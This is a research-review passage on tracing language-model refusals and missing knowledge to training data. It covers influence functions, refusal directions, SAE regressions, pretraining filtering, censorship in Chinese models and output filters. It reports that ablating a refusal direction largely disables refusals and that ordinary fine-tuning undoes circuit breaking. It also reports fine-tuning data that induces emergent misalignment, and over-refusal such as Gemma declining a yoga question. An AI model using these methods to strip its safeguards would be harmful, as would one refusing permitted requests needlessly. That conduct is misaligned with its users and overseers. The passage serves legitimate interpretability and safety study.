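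Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that whole-document scores do dilute evidence in this way, because the evidence was concentrated in a few tokens and the scores averaged over each document. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents were in the top 50.

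The usual training loss makes this worse. As with the two-class model earlier, the gradient of a token's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the token's probability. The factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts confidently, and is only 0.01 when p is 0.99. This is likely to affect stock refusals. After training with refusal statements, Kim and Kim's Llama model had an average entropy of 0.04 for its first token on harmful prompts, which would mean a probability of about 99% for the likelier token if only two were possible. A standard influence score may therefore give almost no weight to the opening of a refusal because the model has learned it so well.

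Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using log-odds instead of log-probabilities, and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, each method found between 35 and 72 percentage points more of the correct documents. In a retraining test on a separate set of facts, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% without them, and most of that gain came from the log-odds. All of these tests used facts with one-token answers, whereas refusals are longer and more varied.

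Token scores also need a sign to show whether a phrase encourages or discourages refusal. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes scoring each token in a training example by the absolute difference in its log-probability between the two adjusted models, which removes the sign.

Yu and colleagues point out that even a signed score does not measure the effect of deleting a token, because the model's activations at each position also carry information from earlier text. If the opening sentence of a refusal scored highly, the investigator would still have to cut it from the training data and retrain the model to measure its effect, as Kim and Kim did.

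## Tracing refusal to data through internal features in Llama 3.2

Scoring a refusal word by word still makes the result depend on particular wording. An investigator can avoid this by using a quantity inside the model as the target function, such as the strength of one SAE feature or the activation along one direction. If the same internal signal comes before "I can't", "I won't" and a reply that only cites the law, a single target covers all three. Habibi and colleagues took this approach furthest for refusal, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their method gives a readable account of what each training pair changed, but the evidence that it identifies the pairs that mattered is weak.

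### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

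Removing r from a model's activations made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding r made it refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to describe the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They measured r right after the instruction, before the model generated any text, so an investigator who uses r as a target doesn't need to write a sample refusal. This would work less well for reasoning models, because their chain of thought may determine whether they refuse.

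A single direction captures some kinds of refusal better than others. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, but the wording differed, from moral judgments to short expressions of confusion. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had refused for other reasons. A direction built from harmful requests is therefore a poor choice for studying abstention.

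An internal target can also turn out to be tied to specific wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a refusal direction made up of several SAE features. Only one of them produces the refusal's opening word, a form of "as", and that feature accounts for the direction's causal effect. Tracing such a direction to training data might mostly find examples that taught the model the opening word, the same problem the internal target was meant to solve. The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, so an investigator studying why a model failed to abstain may have no single feature to trace.

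### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined internal directions with influence functions. Let v be the direction for a concept and a(x, θ) the model's activation on a text x. The target function is

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. A proponent is now a training example that strengthens the concept. The choice of x still matters, because the model needs some text to read. Kowal and colleagues used replies from the fine-tuned model that showed the concept most strongly.

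In one example of the intended benefit, a fine-tuned Qwen model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this reply to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while measuring influence on an "evil" direction identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

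Kowal and colleagues then tested the rankings by retraining, though none of these tests involved refusal. They used four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad, where the bad half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples and measured how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained models were. Removing examples ranked by influence on the concept lowered these traits more than removing those ranked by ordinary influence functions. Removing the lowest-scoring examples instead tended to strengthen the traits, so the reduction did not come just from having less data.

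They also showed how the cheap probe scores described earlier relate to influence functions. If the investigator ignores the Hessian and treats the effect of a parameter change on activations as the same for every text, the score reduces to −v · ∇ₐL(z). This measures how strongly training on z pushes the activations toward the concept. Replacing the gradient with a difference in activations gives

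v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the training reply and y′ is the reply the model would already give. Dropping the second term leaves v · a(x, y), a simple probe. For refusal, the second term matters because a training example teaches little if the model already refuses that prompt, but a simple probe would still score it highly.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simple probe, 142 seconds with the difference in activations and about 20 minutes with either kind of influence function, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The probe did well when the bad training data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely on training data containing wrong mathematics, which made models more "evil" even though the data didn't look evil.

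On a real collection of assistant conversations, the probe gave the best result. Training on all of them raised Qwen2-7B's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that the probe ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This is a useful way to choose data, but the "evil" scores differ too little to be much evidence of which conversations caused the harm.

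### Texts that activate a feature but don't teach the behavior

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* tests whether training on texts that activate a feature also produces the behavior linked to it. Fine-tuning four models on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Artificially strengthening one of the weakened features, which is linked to claims about the assistant's role, cut the share of misaligned replies from Llama-3.1-8B from 22.9% to 1.7%.

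The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 features that could cause misalignment. Many of the top documents concerned villains, domination or abuse. After cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable prompts, the researchers fine-tuned three models, each on documents for a single feature. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of replies were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new prompts and replies inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Training on pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0% at the same learning rate.

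The documents' content therefore contributed, but only in the right form. For example, a novel in which a butler declines an order might activate a refusal feature without teaching an assistant to refuse. The web documents came from a public substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, so the ranking can't show where the features originated.

### From one unit to a model of refusal

Influence functions can also target a single component of a model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used them to trace induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time, to their training data. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, deleting the texts with the highest influence scores, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of these heads, while deleting random texts had little effect. The highest-scoring texts included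 code, markup and strings of repeated gibberish.

However, the heads eventually became about as strong with or without those texts. They also kept developing when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the examples during part of training. The influential texts affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. Some refusal examples may similarly affect how quickly refusal develops more than whether it does, which would be another reason deleting them can have little lasting effect.

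No one has mapped refusal in as much detail as induction heads, which researchers already knew how to measure, so Habibi and colleagues first built a simple statistical model of refusal and then traced changes in that model. They chose layer 10 of Llama 3.2 because removing the refusal direction there stopped refusals on all 16 harmful test prompts, and adding it caused refusals on 15 of 16 harmless ones. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on this layer and kept the 75 features whose average activation differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.

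They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. X is a table of activations with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, and Y contains the log-probability of "I can't" after each prompt. The weights are

W = U⁻¹XᵀY, with U = XᵀX + λI

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The regression's score for a prompt is the sum of each feature's activation multiplied by its weight. For instance, one prompt asked for a story that portrays people with a certain genetic mutation as inferior. A feature for stereotyping protected groups had an activation of 1.94 and a weight of −1.52, so it contributed −2.95. All the features together gave a score of about −31. This was below the cutoff of −27.95, so the regression predicted, correctly, that the model would answer.

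### How well the regression describes refusal

The regression predicts refusal poorly overall. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing "answered". On harmful prompts alone, it was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its largest gain over guessing was on a set with equal numbers of refused and answered harmful prompts, where it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

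Its target, the log-probability of "I can't", is also imperfect. The phrase covers about 88% of the model's refusals, and a random refused prompt has a higher log-probability than a random answered one only about 76% of the time.

The log-probabilities are also hard to reconcile with a later test. The tiny probabilities mentioned earlier had a log-probability cutoff near −28, but Habibi and colleagues report that the same model gives "I can't" an average probability of 63.1% on harmful prompts. The two measurements probably differed in some way, such as whether the text included the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the regression used the wrong position, its weights would describe something other than the chance of refusing.

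Most of the largest weights are negative, including those for several features that detect harmful content. Habibi and colleagues interpret some of these as gaps in the model's safety training. The model refused less often as the feature that responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups became more active, which is separate evidence for their interpretation of that feature. But the signs of the weights are generally hard to interpret because the regression has no intercept (a constant added to every prediction). SAE activations are never negative, so the regression can predict scores near −28 only by giving many features negative weights, whether or not those features make the model more likely to answer.

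### What one training pair changes

Habibi and colleagues studied 200 fine-tuning pairs, half of them refusals of harmful prompts and half ordinary answers to harmless ones. For each pair, they started from the original model, took one gradient step on that pair alone, and measured the results on thousands of other prompts. The step changes the activations by ΔX and the log-probabilities by ΔY. To find the effect on the weights, start from UW = XᵀY and let every quantity change slightly:

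ΔU W + U ΔW ≈ ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY

Solving for the change in the weights gives

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU W), with ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

The term with ΔY captures changes in the model's tendency to say "I can't". The terms with ΔX capture changes in how the model represents the prompts, and ΔU adjusts for changes in how strongly features are active and how much they overlap. Grouping the terms differently makes the result easier to interpret:

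ΔW ≈ U⁻¹[ΔXᵀ(Y − XW) + Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX W)]

The first part depends on the regression's existing errors, Y − XW. The second part is zero if the old weights fully explain the new log-probabilities. A training pair could therefore make the model refuse much more often while hardly changing the weights. The method measures changes in the relationship between features and refusal, not changes in refusal itself.

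A case with one feature, one prompt and no penalty shows the difference. If the activation is 2 and the log-probability is −28, the weight is −14. A step that raises the log-probability to −26 raises the weight to −13. A step that raises only the activation, to 2.8, raises the weight to −10. Judged by the change in weight, the second step encourages refusal four times as much as the first, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to refuse. An intercept would have prevented much of this distortion.

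Separating ΔX from ΔY can still be informative. All 200 pairs made the feature for religious and ethnic groups more associated with refusal, and the refusal pairs had a larger effect. Both kinds of pair changed the feature's activation by about the same amount, so the difference came from the log-probabilities. The pair with the largest effect was a refusal to "identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", which is at least related to ethnicity.

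### The warthog example

One of the refusal pairs is a refusal to "compose a story about murdering a warthog". The table shows some of the weights this pair changed. The z-score is how many standard deviations the change was above or below that feature's average change across all 200 pairs.

| Feature | Change in weight | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | 2.88 |
| Religious and ethnic groups | +0.532 | 2.03 |
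| Everyday editing and trivia | +0.361 | 1.97 |
| Demeaning protected groups | +0.204 | 1.94 |
| Fraud, hoaxes and misinformation | +0.463 | −1.88 |
| Copyright permission | −0.126 | 1.88 |
| Looking up trivia, productivity | +0.944 | 1.78 |

The feature for violent scenes had the most unusual change, as one would hope. But the pair also moved features unrelated to warthogs or violence, and the weight for looking up trivia rose three times as much. Habibi and colleagues call this cross-feature interference, which is plausible because a gradient step changes parameters that many features share.

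The z-scores show that part of the interference is not specific to this pair, and it seems to follow almost any gradient step. The copyright weight moved toward answering, but its z-score is positive, so the average pair moved it even further that way. The warthog refusal also raised the weight for fraud by less than the average pair did.

This matters for judging whether a pair is faulty. Habibi and colleagues also discuss a refused sexual question whose largest effect was on a feature for general harmless questions, and they suggest it may teach the model to be less informative. But that effect's z-score was only 0.46, so it was fairly ordinary.

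The scores also depend on the prompts used to measure them. The training pairs ranked similarly on the two large sets of harmful prompts (a rank correlation of 0.86), but those sets shared many prompts. With random sets of 2,000 prompts, even the sign of the average difference between refusal pairs and harmless pairs could change.

### Removing suspicious refusals and retraining

Habibi and colleagues tried two ways of using the method to clean the 200 pairs. One was an automatic rule that removed pairs whose overall score went against their label, 47 refusals and 39 harmless answers in all. The overall score sums each weight's change multiplied by the weight itself, so it measures whether a pair reinforced the existing weights. The rule counts reinforcement as a push toward refusal, but reinforcing a negative weight pushes away from refusal.

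For the other approach, human reviewers examined the 48 refusals whose scores moved most in the unexpected direction. They removed a pair if none of the ten features it changed most was both relevant to the prompt and pushed in the expected direction. This removed 34 pairs. The reviewers ranked features by size of change instead of z-score, so they may have blamed some pairs for changes that most pairs cause.

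The researchers fine-tuned the model on each version of the data. A language model then judged the first 30 tokens of each fine-tuned model's replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training data | Share of pairs that are refusals | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
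| None (untouched model) | – | 74 | 4 | 0.850 |
| All 200 pairs | 50% | 97 | 38 | 0.795 |
| After automatic removal | 46% | 96 | 36 | 0.800 |
| After human-reviewed removal | 40% | 96 | 28 | 0.840 |

Human-reviewed removal prevented ten false refusals and lost one refusal of a harmful prompt. The automatic rule made almost no difference. The best fine-tuned model was still slightly less accurate than the untouched one, because fine-tuning added more false refusals than correct ones. On a larger test that used the probability of "I can't" instead of judged replies, the untouched model did worst, scoring 0.812, compared with 0.843 after fine-tuning on all the pairs and 0.867 after human-reviewed removal. Whether fine-tuning helped therefore depends on the measure, but human-reviewed removal gave better results than the full dataset in both tests.

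That improvement may have little to do with the features. In the table, false refusals fall as refusals make up a smaller share of the training data. Habibi and colleagues had also added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal, to match the phrase they were measuring. Kim and Kim's experiments showed that training on a fixed opening like this can make a model refuse harmless requests. Removing any 34 refusals would have removed a third of these openings.

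Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random-removal baseline, used only one random seed, and selected pairs and tested the models with overlapping prompts. A better test would remove 34 refusals at random, repeat this with several seeds, and measure false refusals on new prompts. If false refusals still fell from 38 to about 28, the gain would be due to the changed balance of the data rather than the review of features.

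## Information a model does not give: missing data, trained silence and output filters

Removing refusals from a dataset can make a model more informative only if the model has the information and users get to see it. When users don't get a fact from a model, the model may never have learned it, it may have learned the fact and then learned not to state it, or other software may have blocked a reply that included it. These cases look much the same to users, but attribution can find responsible examples in the model's training data only in the second case.

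### Filtering biology text out of pretraining

The clearest evidence about missing data comes from researchers who removed the data themselves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

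The filter began with a blocklist that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. It flagged every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The "strong" version removed every flagged document. The "weak" version used the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

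The unfiltered model got about half of the questions right, while the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, reports that only the strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and that the drop was slight.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which leaves the knowledge in place but trains the model to scramble its activations when it processes the topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid this suppression, and the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their scores. The filtered models did not, because unrelated text couldn't supply facts they had never read. Even after training on 300 million tokens of papers about the filtered topic, they still scored below the unfiltered model.

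When the prompt contained the information, the filtered models could still use it and did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The experiment also tested only small models without assistant training. Filtering seems to work less well on behavior than on knowledge, since removing toxic text from pretraining has not reliably made models resist attempts to elicit toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while general tendencies don't depend on such specific knowledge. That would fit the Gemini experiment, in which dropping the prompts about dates barely reduced date confusion.

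An influence function run on a filtered model's training data would still produce a ranking. The texts that count most against a correct answer might be ones that favor a wrong answer. Their influence could be real, but deleting them would not teach the model the right answer. The experiment traces the gap to the documents that only the unfiltered dataset contains, as a group, but doesn't show which of them mattered. Many probably didn't, since the classifier cleared about half of the flagged documents it checked.

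### Smaller effects at Moonshot and Anthropic

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a more limited cut in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in a test on exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

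The older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest came without the removed data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so it could still draw on whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Better general coding ability probably helped too.

Anthropic considered filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data but decided against relying on this. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, reported that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought better results would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

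Wei gave no figures, which makes the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* hard to explain. More capable models may work out missing facts from related text. Different tests may also account for the contrast, because a model can do badly on recall questions and still help with a practical task, especially if it can search the web.

### Facts that models know but do not state

Models from Chinese developers are a well-studied case of trained silence. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) generated 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them for testing. To score the replies, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such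 questions accurately, and had another model verify the facts.

The Qwen models often refused to answer or gave false answers, but they sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had the information. Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Over ten replies to each question, the original model gave 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned model gave 73%. The fine-tuning data included none of these facts, so the original model must already have contained them.

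The Qwen models could also detect their own false replies. When Casademunt and colleagues presented one of these models' replies as another model's work, the Qwen models assessed its accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did.

These results don't show that every missing fact was suppressed. The fine-tuned model still left out 27% of the facts, some of which it may never have learned. The researchers also favored questions that drew both true and false answers over ones the models always refused, so the findings may not extend to the most heavily restricted subjects.

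Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also made the models more truthful, but training on the same instructions with replies written by a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. The source of the replies mattered, as it did with the swapped replies in Gemini's data. An investigator who searched only for training examples about Tiananmen could miss such influences.

### Political silence from pretraining and post-training

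Most developers of these models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't score the examples and must rely on indirect evidence. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others refused at most 2.8% of the time.

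Decades of censorship have removed much political material from the Chinese-language web, so gaps in pretraining data might explain why Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. Pan and Xu reasoned that, if so, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The difference between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. These results favor deliberate restriction as the main cause, although the study is observational and Pan and Xu don't rule out a contribution from the data.

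*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical request about a foreign or fictional country. Missing facts can't easily explain this, since a model has no facts about a fictional country. Refusals depended more on whether a request could encourage collective action than on whether it criticized the government, and the models also refused requests about peaceful rallies supporting the government.

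Some direct evidence also points to post-training as a source. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found that the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 diverged on prompts about subjects sensitive in China, while those of Llama 2, the control, did not.

Pretraining can still affect what a model says about politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for text that overlapped with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would have left most of the matching documents.

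They then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random web text. All three made its answers more favorable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The experiment shows that pretraining data can lead a model to give a favorable answer instead of a critical one without any refusal training, although it measured tone, not omissions.

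One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu point out that such errors can come from content filtering or from a model making things up when it has little data, so the cause is hard to identify. Omissions are harder to notice than refusals, and they aren't confined to China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures and found some refusals or omissions in all of them, mostly suited to each provider's domestic audience.

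### Replies blocked outside the model

Pan and Xu also documented a case that training data can't fully explain. Given certain prompts, Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, showed a fixed message suggesting a new topic, and the previous conversation then disappeared from the chat history. A language model only generates text, so separate software must have erased the conversation, and it probably supplied the message too.

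A filter may be a trained classifier, like the ones that guard some of Anthropic's models. An investigator could use the classifier's score for the blocked text as the target function and trace it to the classifier's own training examples. If the filter is a list of forbidden words, it has no training examples to score, and the text was blocked because someone put a word on the list.

Open weights make it easier to rule out a filter, because researchers can run the model without the provider's software. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study, R1dacted, that traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the weights and not only to the provider's service. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship also carries over to models distilled from R1, which are trained on its replies. How much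 carries over seems to vary, since Casademunt and colleagues found far fewer falsehoods in a Meta Llama model distilled from R1 than in R1 itself.

A filter on a closed model can make the model appear to lack knowledge. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes tests in which evaluators turned off the system-level safeguards used in the public versions of American models. On 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, the strongest of the comparison models ran code of their choice on an average of 20, while Kimi K3 did so on none. With the safeguards on, blocked replies might have made those models look as incapable as K3.

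One company's filter may create a gap in another company's data. The US government has accused Moonshot of training K3 on replies from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's weak hacking results, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and would have left few such replies to copy. If this hypothesis is correct, scoring K3's training examples would not reveal the cause.

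### Which absent document is responsible?

Blaming a missing answer on a document missing from the training data treats an absence as a cause. Philosophers call this causation by omission. In a common example, a gardener stops watering some plants and they die. The plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the king of Sweden had. If every omission that made such a difference is a cause, the king is as responsible as the gardener.

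Philosophers disagree about how to avoid this conclusion. Helen Beebee denies that omissions are causes but accepts that they can appear in explanations. Sarah McGrath argues that an omission is a cause only when the missing act would have been normal, as watering plants is for a gardener but not for a king.

The problem is worse for training data because anyone can imagine another document that the data could have included. Suppose a model doesn't know the date of a protest. It might have known if its data had included a certain news report, a participant's diary, or a page that repeated the date a thousand times. To single out one of these missing documents as the cause, an investigator needs either a norm for what the data should have contained or another dataset for comparison.

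*Deep Ignorance* compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered datasets that differ by a known set of documents. These documents meet Lipton's requirement for a contrastive explanation because they are present in the training data of the model that can answer and absent from the training data of the one that can't.

For political information, the choice of comparison can determine who seems responsible for missing data. If officials deleted most reports of a protest years before a developer collected every remaining page about it, the developer's data is complete compared with the existing web but missing a great deal compared with an uncensored one. The officials, not the developer, are responsible for that gap. No uncensored copy of the Chinese web exists, so researchers need a substitute. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compares Baidu Baike, a Chinese company's encyclopedia,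 with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government does not control. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard because blocking it in China has left it much smaller than Baidu Baike. The comparison also cannot reveal gaps where neither encyclopedia covers an event.

### Scoring documents that were never in the data

Investigators can use influence functions to score candidate documents. The formula needs only the gradient of a document's loss at the trained parameters, so the document doesn't have to be in the training set. The predicted effect of adding one copy of document z to N training examples is I(z)/N, the negative of the earlier prediction for deleting an example.

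A model that predicts the end of a sentence by counting shows how the estimate can fail. One of the model's 100 training sentences has the right ending, so the model gives that ending a probability of p = 0.01 and a log-probability of −4.61. Another sentence with the right ending has an influence of (1 − p)/p = 99 on that log-probability.

| Sentences added | Predicted rise in log-probability | Actual rise | Actual new probability |
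|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 2/101, or about 0.02 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 2.30 | 11/110, or 0.10 |

The prediction for ten sentences is impossible, because it would raise the probability above 1. The problem gets worse as the information becomes rarer, since (1 − p)/p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The estimate is therefore least reliable for information that is missing altogether. The modified Hessians that researchers use for large models keep the scores finite, but they don't remove this source of error.

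Even a perfect score would only predict how training on a document would affect the model, not show why the model lacks the answer. The score depends on the document's text and the trained model, so a report that a filter deleted before training would score the same as an identical report that the investigator wrote this morning, although only the deleted report could be part of the reason the model lacks the answer. To establish whether it was, the investigator needs records of which documents existed, which ones the developer collected and why some were left out.

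Researchers could test the forecasts on a harmless subject, such as chess openings. They could filter documents on the subject out of a small model's pretraining data, score the removed documents for a set of questions, restore the highest-scoring ones, and train the model again. If it answered more of the questions than a model trained with an equal number of randomly chosen chess documents restored, the scores would be useful for deciding what to add. Influence functions may do better here than they did at choosing abstention examples to delete, because no other chess documents would be left in the data to compensate for the removed ones.

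### Telling the three causes apart

An output filter can hide trained silence, and trained silence can hide a gap in the data, so it makes sense to check for a filter first and for missing data last.

1. Run the model without the surrounding software. Anyone can do this with open weights, but for a closed model the provider has to do it. If the information appears, a filter was responsible.
2. If it doesn't appear, look for signs that the model knows it. Occasional correct answers are one sign. The ability to tell true statements from false ones is another, provided the statements are not easy to guess. If the model starts giving the information after training on unrelated text, as the Qwen model did, it must have known it already.
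3. If there are such signs, treat the silence as learned. Trace it to the post-training examples, and check the result with a retraining test.
4. If there are no signs of knowledge, put the information in the prompt. A model that merely lacked it should now be able to use it, as the filtered biology models did. A model that still fails may have learned to avoid the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even with the relevant passage in front of them.
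5. Search the training data for the information. If it is absent, choose a comparison dataset that contains it, add the missing documents and retrain. Adding the same number of unrelated documents provides the baseline.

The search may also find the information in the training data even though the model shows no sign of having learned it. The information may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, or later training may have suppressed it too thoroughly for these checks to detect. An earlier copy of the model can help separate these explanations. If the model had learned the information by the end of pretraining, the investigator should look for the cause in post-training.

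A missing answer may also have more than one cause. A chatbot's training data might contain little about a protest, its training might have taught it to avoid the subject, and a filter might block the protest's name. Turning off the filter would then not change what the user sees, even though the filter would block an answer if the model gave one. The investigator would have to test the filter separately by giving it a correct answer written by someone else.
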